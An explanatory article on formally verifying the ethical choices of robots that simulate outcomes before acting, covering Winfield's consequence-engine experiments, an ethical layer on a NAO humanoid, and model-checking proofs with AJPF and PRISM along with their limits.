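# Formal Verification of Ethical Choices by Robots That Simulate Outcomes Before Acting

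## What does it mean to verify a robot's ethical choice?

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists have long used it on hardware and communication protocols. Since the early 2010s a small group of researchers, most of them in Britain, has also applied it to experimental robots that make ethical choices. Each robot simulates the actions open to it before it moves, estimates how much harm each would do, and carries out the least harmful. The researchers use proofs to establish whether the software, given its own predictions, could ever pick a worse action when a better one was available.

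Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explained their design using a situation in which a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a nearby robot can block the way. The robot can move ahead to the left, straight ahead or ahead to the right, or it can stand still. These are its candidate actions, the actions it actually considers at that moment. Before moving, it simulates itself, the person and the ground around them. This simulation is its world model (called an "internal model" in many papers). A component called the consequence engine runs the world model once for each candidate action, then filters the actions by their predicted harm. Each predicted outcome gets one harm score for the robot and another for the person. Winfield and colleagues suggested 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

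| Candidate action | Robot's score | Person's score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues added a rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself; otherwise it takes the action that leaves the person least unsafe. Here the least unsafe action for the person is for the robot to go right and bump into her.

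An "ethical layer" is a separate part of a robot's control software that predicts the outcomes of possible actions and evaluates them against a set of ethical rules. The term comes from *An Architecture for Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016). The layer runs alongside the ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. When needed, the layer vetoes an action that the controller proposes or replaces it with a better one, depending on the design.

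### Testing and model checking

An engineer can run the robot many times to see whether the software always applies its rule, but each test covers only one run. Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, for one that breaks a stated property.

A toy program shows the difference. It takes two yes/no inputs: whether a person is in danger, and whether the robot's battery is low. It applies three rules in order. If the battery is low, the robot goes to the charger. Otherwise, if a person is in danger, it blocks the way. Otherwise, it carries on. The property to check is that the robot blocks the way whenever a person is in danger.

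| Person in danger? | Battery low? | Action | Property holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Carry on | Yes |
| No | Yes | Go to charger | Yes |
| Yes | No | Block the way | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Go to charger | No |

A tester might try the robot with nothing wrong, then with a low battery, then with a person in danger, and see the right behaviour three times. The model checker also checks the fourth row, where the battery is low and a person is in danger, and reports it as a counterexample. If the programmer swaps the first two rules, all four rows satisfy the property. This is a proof because the four rows cover every case.

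With four cases, a tester could do the same. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay named after a maxim of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, notes that Dijkstra himself accepted that trying every input proves a program correct when the inputs are finite. But robots run over time. If both inputs can change at every step, the toy program has 16 possible input histories after two steps and more than a million after ten, and a robot that never switches off has infinitely many. A model checker handles this by tracking states instead of histories. A program with finitely many states must eventually return to one the checker has already explored, and nothing new can follow from there.

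In *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis describe the method that won them the 2007 Turing Award, in which an algorithm checks whether a model satisfies a formula of temporal logic and, if it does not, produces a run that exposes the fault. In a solo lecture with the same title, Clarke limits the method to systems that have finitely many states or that engineers can reduce to such a system. This restriction matters a good deal for robots. Even in a finite system, each extra yes/no variable can double the number of states. Clarke calls this the state explosion problem and says he spent 27 years trying to overcome it.

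### Always, eventually and "believes"

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two that matter most here are □, read "always" (now and at every later moment), and ◇, read "eventually" (now or at some later moment). Fisher and Dennis, in their tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy*, illustrate ◇ with a program that picks a number x from 1 to 4 at random and then moves x one step at a time towards 2. It has four possible runs: 2 alone; 1 then 2; 3 then 2; and 4, 3, 2. To check the property ◇(x = 2), "eventually x equals 2", the model checker searches for a run in which its negation, □(x ≠ 2), "x never equals 2", is true. There is no such run, so the original property holds. If there were one, it would be a counterexample.

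Robots need one more operator. B stands for "believes", and it lets a formula refer to the information that the program holds at a given moment. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, use it in a property of a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The formula means that whenever the robot believes it can leave the area, it believes it has found a survivor or it believes the area is empty. This can be true even if the robot's sensors have missed a survivor under the rubble. Fisher and colleagues do not count the robot's decision as incorrect in that case, because it decided as well as its information allowed.

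### Programs with explicit beliefs

A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent is a program whose author writes its decisions as rules over explicitly stored data. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. The term "belief" is technical and doesn't imply that the program has a mind. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Fisher and colleagues give an example of a rule for a program with the goal of eating. If the program believes that it has money and does not believe that it has food, it sets itself the goal of going to the shop, buys food, sets itself the goal of going home, eats, and stores the belief that it has eaten. A BDI agent repeatedly collects perceptions, stores them as beliefs, selects a rule whose conditions match, and carries it out.

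In the case of the hole, the store might contain the entries "going right ends in a collision" and "standing still ends with the person in the hole", and a rule would compare them. Because the grounds for the decision are stored as separate entries, a model checker can look them up at the moment of choice. It can then check in each state whether the following statement is true: "If the program selected going right, it believed that every other action was at least as bad for the person."

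Verifying a choice is much harder when the decision comes from a single formula. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, explain that an earlier design reduced the simulation results to one number per action. This was efficient and easy to tune, but people found it difficult to follow, and arbitrary numerical values tend to make the search space infinite or at least very large. So they rewrote the decision as BDI rules. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe this choice as a compromise, because symbolic programs such as BDI agents are often more transparent and easier to verify, while machine-learned ones typically scale better. They regard the assurance of autonomous systems in general as unresolved.

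Most of the proofs about ethical robots use AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for BDI agents. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program on a modified version of the virtual machine that executes Java code. The modified machine records each point where the program could take more than one path, then backtracks and follows the others. A monitor checks each run for violations of the property being verified. Researchers replace the outside world with a verification environment that supplies random inputs. AJPF explores every possible result of each random choice, so the program is tested against every combination of inputs.

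Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out the language in which AJPF's users write properties. Besides B and the temporal operators it has four others:

- G f: the agent has the goal f.
- I f: the agent has the goal f and has selected a plan to achieve it.
- A f: the last action to change the environment was the agent doing f.
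- P f: f is true in the environment, which may itself be a simulation.

AJPF has the advantage of checking the agent program itself. Traditional model checking uses a separately built model of the program, which may differ from the code. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which presents a rival method, describes the framework behind AJPF as the first comprehensive approach to verifying BDI programs. However, Fisher and Dennis report that AJPF takes minutes or hours where conventional tools take seconds.

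### Separating the decision from motors and sensors

A proof about a BDI agent covers only part of a robot. Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into layers and use a different kind of evidence for each. Engineers test the hardware in real environments. They study continuous control, such as steering along a path, with mathematical analysis and simulated trials. They exhaustively check only the top layer, the agent that makes the high-level choices.

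One reason to verify the agent rather than the whole system is that the agent's states are discrete, so a model checker can cover them. Continuous motion has infinitely many possible states, but the agent typically receives yes/no alerts that some value has crossed a threshold and rarely uses exact sensor readings. More fundamentally, nobody can model the real world precisely, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues add that proofs about a whole system and its surroundings rest on assumptions in the model that even the modellers may overlook. They prefer to check the agent against every possible input and to state any further assumption openly.

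This changes the property. The traditional safety requirement is □¬bad: nothing bad ever happens. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, which they gloss as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". (Strictly, the formula requires a little more than the gloss, since a program may hold no belief either way.) Fisher and colleagues give a companion rule for intentions:

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬I φ

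If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

In their satellite example, no one can prove that the satellite always stays on its path, because a broken fuel line may knock it off. But engineers can examine whether its sensors will detect the deviation. A model checker can then prove that once the agent believes it is off the path, it will form the intention to return. The attempt may still fail. If separate analysis shows that the path-planning software brings the satellite back, the researchers can add that result as an assumption and derive a stronger theorem about the whole system.

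Fisher and colleagues also appeal to how people judge one another. We call people safe if they take in the available information and competently make the safest choice they can see, and we distinguish those who cause danger knowingly from those who do so by mistake. The researchers note that aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. If a program replaces the pilot, engineers can examine that assumption directly.

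The analogy is limited because we also blame people for not looking. A driver who sincerely believes the road is empty but never checked the mirror is not a safe driver. Fisher and colleagues separate whether an autonomous system chooses correctly given its beliefs from whether those beliefs are accurate, and they say that their article deals only with the choice. Bremner and colleagues write that we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing, but we can show that it acts "for the right reasons". That description is generous, because the proof shows only that the action follows from the stored beliefs by the programmed rules. Whether those are good reasons depends on whether the beliefs are true and whether the rules deserve to be followed.

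### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls the robot at the hole "verifiably ethical" could therefore be making any of three claims.

Verifying a robot's ethical choice can mean checking that the robot picks whichever of its candidate actions it predicts will do the least harm. This is a claim about a program, so a model checker can prove or disprove it.

Another is that the predictions are true. If the person had seen the hole and was about to step around it, the robot would bump into her unnecessarily, even though its software worked exactly as proved. Finding out how often this happens takes experiments and measurements, because AJPF has no access to the actual person or hole.

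The remaining claim is that the robot scores harm correctly, so that a collision deserves a 4 and a fall a 10, and that the person's score should count before the robot's. For a frail person, a low-speed collision might be much worse than a 4 suggests. In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) separate proofs that a program implements its ethical theory correctly from checks that its developers have identified the correct ethical rules. They compare this to the engineer's distinction between building the system correctly and building the correct system. They argue that agreement from the people affected does not show that the rules are correct, because people can approve a set of rules without seeing its consequences.

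In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied AJPF to a consequence engine for the case of the hole. They acknowledged that the engine can perform no better than its simulator allows and that it relies on ethical priorities someone else has already set.

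## How does a robot work out which action does least harm?

The robot at the hole decides in five steps. It tracks its surroundings, simulates each candidate action, scores the results, applies an ethical rule to the scores and selects one of the remaining actions. Winfield and colleagues assigned each step to a separate part of the software.

An object tracker first locates the robot, the person and the hole, and the consequence engine sets the world model to match. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, a later paper on storytelling robots, the world model contains a model of the surroundings, a model of the robot, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. The simulation needs this copy because the controller keeps reacting while the robot moves. If the real robot would swerve around an obstacle, the simulated one must swerve too, or the prediction will be wrong.

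An "action evaluator" turns each simulated outcome into harm scores, and the "safety/ethical logic" then applies the rule to those scores. Because the two are separate, engineers can change whose harm takes priority without changing the estimate of how dangerous a fall is. The engine passes its results to the part of the controller that selects actions only after it has tested every candidate. Winfield, in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), describes the engine as a governor, which blocks bad actions but does not steer the robot. "Bad" can mean unsafe, unethical or forbidden by a safety standard, depending on what the robot is for.

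### Running the rule on the four actions

Here are the scores for the hole again, with the actions that survive a purely selfish rule and those that survive the ethical one.

| Candidate action | Robot's score | Person's score | Kept by a selfish rule? | Kept by the ethical rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | No | No |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
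| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Yes | No |

Because the person's scores differ, the ethical rule keeps only the action with the lowest of them, ahead right.

If the person is too far away to reach, she falls whatever the robot does, and her scores are all 10. Because the scores are equal, the rule keeps the actions that are safe for the robot, so the robot does not damage itself when it cannot help her. The rule does the same when she is in no danger and her scores are all 0.

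The rule as written can still allow the robot to go into the hole. Suppose the person is standing safely off to the right and can only come to harm if the robot bumps into her. Her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they are not equal, the rule keeps every action that scores 0 for her, including straight ahead, which takes the robot into the hole. The Java reimplementation by Dennis and colleagues removes that action by filtering the surviving actions a second time by the robot's own score.

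### Half a second per decision

Winfield and colleagues built the design on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and kept its surroundings very simple. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A second e-puck served as the proxy human. It could avoid obstacles but had no information about the hole. The ethical robot used its own infrared sensors only to avoid nearby obstacles, and otherwise relied on an external camera system that tracked the robots' positions. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so it ran on a laptop connected to the robot over WiFi. The researchers had programmed the surroundings into the simulation in advance, so the robot could not have responded if someone had moved the hole.

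The engine repeated its whole cycle every half second, which limited how much it could simulate. The simulator, Stage, ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle allowed about 300 seconds of simulated time. The researchers chose to look 10 seconds ahead, long enough for the robot to travel up to a metre and the proxy human 70 cm. The engine could therefore test about 30 candidate actions per cycle. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut the number to 15.

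Each candidate action was a point for the robot to drive to. A grid over the whole arena would have required too many simulations, so the researchers laid a grid of six by five points over one square metre around the hole and the goal. The robot therefore chose the least harmful of roughly 30 destinations. It did not consider positions between the grid points or outside the square, even if one of them would have been better.

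With 30 candidates instead of four hand-picked ones, the researchers needed a formula to produce the scores. They used potential functions, which give every point in the arena a number. One function drew the robot towards its goal. A stronger one drew it towards a proxy human, but was zero unless the simulation showed that the proxy was in danger. The software added the two at each grid point and then took account of the danger predicted for each robot.

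Dennis and colleagues describe the result as a weighted sum of four considerations: how close the action takes the robot to its goal, whether it endangers the robot, whether it leaves a proxy human in danger, and how close it takes the robot to the proxy humans. The robot carried out the action with the highest total. (In this sum, unlike in the harm scores, higher is better.)

So the physical robot did not run the if-then rule in its simple form. A weighted sum can imitate a strict priority, but only with suitable weights. Suppose progress towards the goal earns up to 10 points and leaving a person in danger loses 100. No amount of progress can then make up for letting her fall. If leaving her in danger lost only 5 points, the robot would sometimes let her fall to take a more convenient route to its goal. Dennis and colleagues report that Winfield's team chose weights that made danger to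 a person work as a veto. But someone reading the program would have to work that out from the sizes of the weights, and the team checked the behaviour only by running the robot.

### One proxy human in danger, then two

The researchers ran three sets of trials. In the first, the ethical robot was alone, and the direct route from its start to its goal led into the hole. The robot went round the hole every time.

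The second experiment added a proxy human that drove straight at the hole. In a typical run, the engine predicted the fall about four seconds after the start, and the robot left its route to cut across the proxy's path. The proxy's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and the ethical robot went on to reach its goal after about 15 seconds. The robot saved the proxy in every run, largely because the proxy always turned away from obstacles. A person might step round the robot and carry on towards the hole.

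The third set had two proxy humans, both heading for the hole from the same distance. The robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of the 33 runs and both in 9%. In a blog post on the experiment, Winfield reports that it saved exactly one in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

Those 14 failures are the most interesting result, because the robot clearly had time to save one of the two proxies. The videos showed that it would start towards one proxy, then turn towards the other when the engine predicted danger for that one. By the time it had switched, it was too late to save either. In one such run, the robot detected both dangers 5.7 seconds after the start. By the 10.5-second mark it had missed its chance, and it then turned back and drove to its goal.

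Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to noise. The two proxies never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine predicted danger for one slightly before the other. Because the engine made a new decision only twice a second, the robot could get a head start towards that proxy. Once it had turned the first proxy away, it faced the same situation as in the second set of trials, and if there was enough time it saved the other as well. The 58% is therefore a poor guide to how often such a robot would succeed elsewhere, because it depends on how evenly the researchers balanced the dilemma and how much their robots varied.

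The team could have added a tie-breaking rule. They decided against it, partly to test a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. In their workshop slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attributed the indecision to the robot being in effect "memoryless", because it kept no record of what it had decided half a second earlier. They also considered having it remember its first decision and stick to it, but called that "just as bad", presumably because the robot could keep driving towards someone who had already turned away. Even so, in this arena, a robot that stuck to its first choice would probably have saved at least one proxy more than 58% of the time.

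The lack of memory also had a benefit. The engine assumed that a proxy human would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed, which was never quite true. But it made a new prediction from the tracked positions every half second, so the error shrank as the robot got closer, and the robot met the proxy reliably. With two proxies, starting afresh also allowed the robot to abandon a rescue.

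Every half-second, the robot may choose an action that it predicts will be no worse than any other, yet still end up saving nobody. A proof about single choices would not reveal this failure. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) identifies the same limit in consequence engines and related designs, which judge individual actions or short plans. It proposes scoring whole courses of behaviour instead, using a running total of how far the machine has departed from acceptable behaviour.

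### An ethical layer on a humanoid robot

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) added an ethical layer to a NAO, a small humanoid robot that could walk and take orders. They started with a common three-level controller. The top level sets goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks a goal into tasks, such as opening the door, and the bottom level turns tasks into movements, such as raising an arm. The ethical layer is a fourth level that can check proposals from any of the other three before the robot acts on them. A simulation module predicts the outcome of each proposal for the robot and the person, and an evaluation module combines the predictions into one number, the action's desirability. Because the layer is separate, engineers can examine and verify it on its own.

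Vanderelst and Winfield took the robot's ethical rules from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. The researchers wanted a well-known set of ranked rules to test the design with, and did not claim that these laws are good ethics.

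A second NAO acted as a proxy for the human. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and had two small tables, A and B. Before each experiment, the researchers designated one table as dangerous. About once a second, the ethical robot used the direction of the proxy's gaze to work out which table it was heading for, and predicted that it would walk there in a straight line. The ethical robot's candidate actions were going to A, going to B, or going to one of three points along the proxy's predicted path. It dropped any point it could not reach before the proxy did. If the proxy was standing still, only A and B remained.

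Five candidates is few compared with the e-puck's 30. Vanderelst and Winfield defended this number by citing research suggesting that people consider only two or three strategies at a time, and they noted that a short list keeps the robot responsive.

The desirability score began with distances. For each candidate action the simulation gave the final distance d, in metres, between the proxy human and the dangerous table, and a formula turned this into a safety value between 0 and 1:

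safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The safety value was about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm away and 0.92 at 50 cm. The robot's own safety came from the same formula. If the proxy's safety was 0.75 or less, which corresponds to a distance of about 36 cm or less, the desirability was the proxy's safety alone. If it was above 0.75, the desirability combined the robot's own safety with a bonus for following an order or a penalty for ignoring one. The order always counted for more than the robot's safety. The layer then imposed the best action on the controller if that action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, a margin meant to stop the robot from switching back and forth over trivial differences.

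The researchers ran four experiments of five trials each, changing only the robots' destinations, the orders and which table was dangerous.

| Experiment | Dangerous table | Proxy human | Order to the robot | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B | Stands still | None | Gave up its initial goal, B, and went to A |
| 2. Obedience | B | Stands still | Go to B | Went to B |
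| 3. Human safety | A | Walks to A | None | Blocked the proxy, then went to B |
| 4. Safety against obedience | A | Walks to A | Go to B | Blocked the proxy first, then obeyed |

In the third experiment, the robot came closer to the dangerous table than the proxy human did, because it could stop the proxy only by blocking its path. The earlier preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots*, describes a control for the fourth experiment. When the proxy walked to a safe table, the robot immediately followed its order to go to a dangerous one, so it disobeyed only when disobeying protected the proxy.

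These results show that the design works on hardware, but in conditions that favoured it. The ethical robot could walk more than twice as fast as the proxy, at about 8 cm a second compared with 3. The researchers had also programmed the proxy to stop whenever the two came within half a metre of each other, as the simulation assumed it would.

The NAO also had trouble with the dilemma involving two proxy humans. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports that in three of five trials the robot set off towards one proxy and then switched to the other. He called it "pathologically indecisive" and blamed the constant re-evaluation, as he had with the e-puck. In other experiments, the robot could revise its model of the proxy. It called out "danger!", and if the proxy answered that it had understood, the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and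 did not intervene.

### Why a single score is hard to model check

A single desirability score is quick to compute and easy to tune. It also makes the robot's ethics easy to change, for better or worse. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), Vanderelst and Winfield used the same kind of layer to make a robot competitive or aggressive.

The ranking of the three laws is now only implicit in the threshold of 0.75, the shape of the safety curve and the size of the bonus for obedience. The preprint used a different formula, in which any order removed the robot's own safety from the calculation, so in the second experiment both tables scored the same and the layer did not interfere. In the published version, the robot obeyed because ignoring the order lowered the score. Both formulas produced the right behaviour in all four experiments, so finding where they would produce different behaviour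 requires checking every case.

Model checking is meant to provide such a check, but the robot's distances can be arbitrary numbers, which Bremner and colleagues point out are a problem for this method. If we round every distance to the nearest millimetre and let it vary over three metres, each distance has about 3,000 possible values. The robot compares five actions, each with one distance for the proxy human and one for itself, so there are ten distances and about 6 × 10³⁴ combinations. No model checker can go through those one by one, and without the rounding there would be infinitely many.

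An ethical rule that only compares actions, for example by which one leaves the person safer, doesn't need the exact distances. Ignoring ties, there are 120 ways to rank five actions by the person's safety and another 120 ways to rank them by the robot's, so a computer can cover every case by checking 14,400 combinations. The later NAO controller, by Bremner and colleagues, compares actions this way, one criterion at a time.

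Dennis and colleagues also left out the potential functions for their first proof about a consequence engine. They went back to whole-number harm scores and wrote the priority order into the program as an explicit list.

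## Can a model checker prove that the robot picks the least harmful action?

AJPF checks Java programs, but Winfield's team had written their consequence engine in Python. Dennis and colleagues therefore wrote a new engine in Java in less than a week and verified that one.

The team verified the new engine in two settings. In the first, the engine governed a robot in a tiny simulated world with two humans and a hole. In the second, the team removed the simulated world and gave the engine every combination of predictions from a fixed list.

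### Two rules and a filter

Dennis and colleagues define a consequence engine as a collection of eight items, ⟨ce, ag, ξ, A, An, SA, EP, f_ES⟩:

- ce and ag are the names of the consequence engine and of the agent it serves, here the robot's control program.
- ξ is the environment, which supplies the world model.
- A is the list of candidate actions.
- An is the same list with predicted outcomes attached to each action.
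- SA is the list of actions that the engine has kept.
- EP is the priority order, such as "human, then robot".
- f_ES turns each kind of outcome into a harm score.

An outcome is a pair such as ⟨human, hole⟩, which means that a human has fallen into the hole.

The engine applies two rules. The first, Model Applicable Actions, runs the world model once for each candidate action and stores the results:

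An′ = {⟨a, os⟩ : a ∈ A and os = ξ.model(a)}

Here os is the list of outcomes that the world model predicts for action a. The second rule, Evaluating Outcomes, filters those results and stores the remaining ones in SA. Neither rule changes anything else, so applying them cannot alter the engine's scores or priorities.

The filter takes the actors in priority order. For each actor h it adds up the harm scores of everything that would happen to h under a given action. It then keeps the actions with the lowest total:

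harm(h, a) = the sum of f_ES(o) over every outcome o predicted for h under a

keep(h, X) = {a ∈ X : harm(h, a) ≤ harm(h, b) for every b ∈ X}

With the order "human, then robot", the final list is keep(robot, keep(human, A)). The second pass filters only the actions that survived the first, so an action removed in the human's pass cannot return, however good it is for the robot. If there is at least one candidate action, the filter keeps at least one, because any non-empty finite list of totals has a lowest value. The engine therefore always has an action to take, even when every option is terrible.

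When several actions remain, the robot chooses among them using its ordinary selection method. In this implementation, it takes the one that ends closest to the goal.

### Changing the order of priority

In the original hole example, the human's scores for moving ahead left, straight ahead, ahead right and standing still are 10, 10, 4 and 10. The robot's are 0, 10, 4 and 0. The result depends on whether the human's scores or the robot's take priority.

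| Priority order | Kept after the first pass | Kept after the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Human, then robot | Ahead right | Ahead right |
| Robot, then human | Ahead left, stand still | Ahead left, stand still |

The two robots' code differs only in the order of two words in a list. With the human first, the second pass has nothing left to compare, and the robot bumps into her. With the robot first, "ahead left" and "stand still" both score 0. The human falls in either case, so the pass for her doesn't separate them, and the robot takes the one that brings it nearer to its goal.

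Even this short filter needed debugging. *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), the public notebook of the Verifiable Autonomy research project, includes a bug fix made six days after the first commit. The fix made the engine go down the whole priority list and reject actions for each actor in turn, so that it would look for the best action for everyone, including those with low priority.

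A more consequential change came the next day, when the engine began adding the scores for each type of actor instead of using only the worst one. The priority order ranks types of actor, and both humans in the simulated world belong to one type. Suppose one action lets both humans fall and another lets only one fall. The worst score is 10 in both cases, so the earlier engine treats the actions as equal and may let both humans fall. Adding the scores gives 20 and 10, so the engine now chooses the action that saves one of them.

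Dennis and colleagues explain that adding the scores also accounts for several harms to the same actor and is meant to minimise the number of people harmed, though it doesn't always do so. It can also lead to choices that some people would reject. If a low-speed collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, three collisions add up to 12, so the engine would let one person fall rather than have the robot bump into three.

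### Two humans on a five-by-five grid

A model checker needs a finite number of states, which the physical arena does not have. Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid and put the hole in the centre. The robot and the two humans start in a column along one side, and the hole lies between the robot and its goal. The robot can travel in a straight line to any square in one time step. Each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step, unless the robot collides with that human.

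To predict the outcome of a move, the world model calculates which squares the robot would cross. If one of them contains the hole, the model predicts that the robot will fall in. If a human is standing on one, it predicts a collision. It treats a human on a square next to the hole as about to fall. The robot cannot tell that a human is in danger until the human has started to move.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because in some runs a human does. In the researchers' example, human 2 is one step from the hole and the robot is on the far side. The robot can only travel in a straight line, so it would fall in before it reached the human.

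The researchers then looked for a narrower property that might be true. They gave the robot two extra pieces of information: whether a human was in danger, and whether the robot had a safe path to that human. Neither affected what the robot did, but AJPF could now refer to them. The property for human 1 is:

□((B danger(h1) ∧ B path_to(h1)) → □¬B fallen(h1))

AJPF proved that whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to human 1, it will never believe, then or later, that human 1 has fallen into the hole. It also proved the equivalent property for human 2. In the slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) gives a slightly different condition, that a safe route to the human must exist every time the robot believes there is danger.

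Surprisingly, the property is true for both humans. If both step towards the hole at the same moment, the robot has to choose between them, and one might fall even though the robot had a clear path to each. Dennis and colleagues say they would not necessarily have expected the proof to succeed. It did because, whenever both humans were in danger, the hole happened to lie between the robot and human 2. There was then no safe path between them, so the property did not apply to human 2.

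This came from the robot's first move. Neither human has moved yet, so the robot sees no danger and heads for its goal. It cannot get there in one step, and it always goes to the far corner, which is as close to the goal as it can safely get. From that corner, the hole blocks its way to human 2. The researchers note that the result would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally distant squares, so which human was at risk depended on a tie-breaking rule that nobody wrote with ethics in mind.

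Dennis's slides use the term "scenario probing" for this kind of check, in which a developer explores a specific setting to see whether the system makes the right choice there. It is useful for finding problems, but a proof for one grid provides little evidence about the system's choices on another.

### How often does a human fall?

AJPF reports whether a bad run exists. To find out how likely one is, the researchers exported the grid program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. The exported model had only 58 states and 72 transitions, and PRISM calculated each result in a few thousandths of a second.

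Dennis and colleagues report that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. The second figure appears to be the wrong way round. The raw output in Verifiable Autonomy's notebook shows the question that produced it:

P=? [G ¬human2hole]

In PRISM, G means "always", so this formula gives the probability that human 2 is never in the hole. The result was 0.71875, so human 2 falls with probability 0.28125, or 9 times in 32.

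The notebook also contains results from before the engine began adding harm scores. Converted into probabilities of falling, the two sets compare as follows.

| Event | Engine counts only the worst outcome | Engine adds the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches its goal | 1 | 1 |
| Human 1 falls | 0.125 | 0 |
| Human 2 falls | 0.28125 | 0.28125 |
| Both fall | 0.0625 | 0 |

The change to the scoring saved human 1 in every run without making human 2 worse off. Because human 1 now never falls on this grid, the conditional property for human 1 would be true whatever condition the researchers had attached to it, so it is less informative than it looks. The condition about a safe path does matter for human 2, who sometimes falls.

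Human 1 is always safe, so the robot saves at least one human every time, and the chance that both survive is 0.71875. In the physical trials by Winfield and colleagues, the e-puck saved both proxies in 9% of runs and at least one in about 58%. Dennis and colleagues give two reasons why their results differ so much from these. The grid is much cruder than the arena, since the robot can cross it in a single step. The humans on the grid also move at random, whereas the proxy robots drove steadily towards the hole. Both explanations apply whether the figure for human 2 is the chance of survival or of harm.

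PRISM's arithmetic is exact for this model, but the 50% chance that a human steps towards the hole was invented rather than measured, and a different value would generally give a different answer. According to the notebook, AJPF also wrongly labelled the final states in the export with facts from the states before them. Dennis worked around this by adding the options in a particular order, and noted that the bug still needed a proper fix.

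### Checking the engine against every prediction

Dennis and colleagues verified the engine alone to get a result that does not depend on a grid. AJPF's properties can refer to a program's beliefs, but the engine had none. So they extended it to store as beliefs the predicted outcomes of every action and the list of actions it had selected.

They then wrote a verification environment with four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. The actions have no content. There is no left or right, only a name and a set of predicted outcomes. When the engine asks what an action will do, the environment returns a random selection from four possible outcomes:

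- the human falls into the hole
- the robot falls into the hole
- the human is in a collision
- the robot is in a collision

Each of the four outcomes is either present or absent, so an action has 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions. Four actions have 16⁴ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of predictions, and AJPF explored them all. Many are physically impossible in the grid world, such as those in which the robot collides but no human does. Including them does not weaken the proof, and it means the researchers don't have to decide which predictions a faulty simulator might produce.

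The first theorem is about the human's safety. Write S(a) for "the engine believes that it has selected a", and HH(a) for "the engine believes that a ends with the human in the hole". Then:

□((S(a₁) ∧ HH(a₁)) → (HH(a₂) ∧ HH(a₃) ∧ HH(a₄)))

The engine only selects an action that it predicts will end with the human in the hole if it predicts the same outcome for every other action.

The second theorem covers the robot. Write RH(a) for a prediction that the robot falls and HC(a) for a prediction that the human is in a collision:

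□((S(a₁) ∧ RH(a₁)) → for each i from 2 to 4, (HH(aᵢ) ∨ RH(aᵢ) ∨ HC(aᵢ)))

If the engine selects an action that sends the robot into the hole, every other action would either do the same or hurt the human. The other actions cannot include one that leads only to a collision affecting the robot alone, because the engine should prefer that to a fall. Dennis and colleagues report similar theorems for the other outcomes and conclude that the engine follows the order of priorities they intended.

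A reader can confirm the first theorem by hand, using the scores 4 and 10. An action in which the human falls has a human total of at least 10, and an action without a fall has a human total of at most 4. The filter therefore removes any action with a fall if one without a fall is available. This argument works for any number of actions, but it concerns the filter's definition, whereas AJPF checked the Java code that is supposed to implement it. According to the notebook, that code had contained mistakes only a week earlier.

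The hand argument also shows that the proof assumes at most one human collision per action, which keeps the total for any action without a fall at or below 4. This always holds in the verification environment, because each outcome can occur only once per action. With three people nearby, however, the alternative to one fall could be three collisions, which total 12. The engine would then select the fall even though another action avoided it, and the first theorem would be false. The proof is valid for the cases it covers, but these do not include a group of three people.

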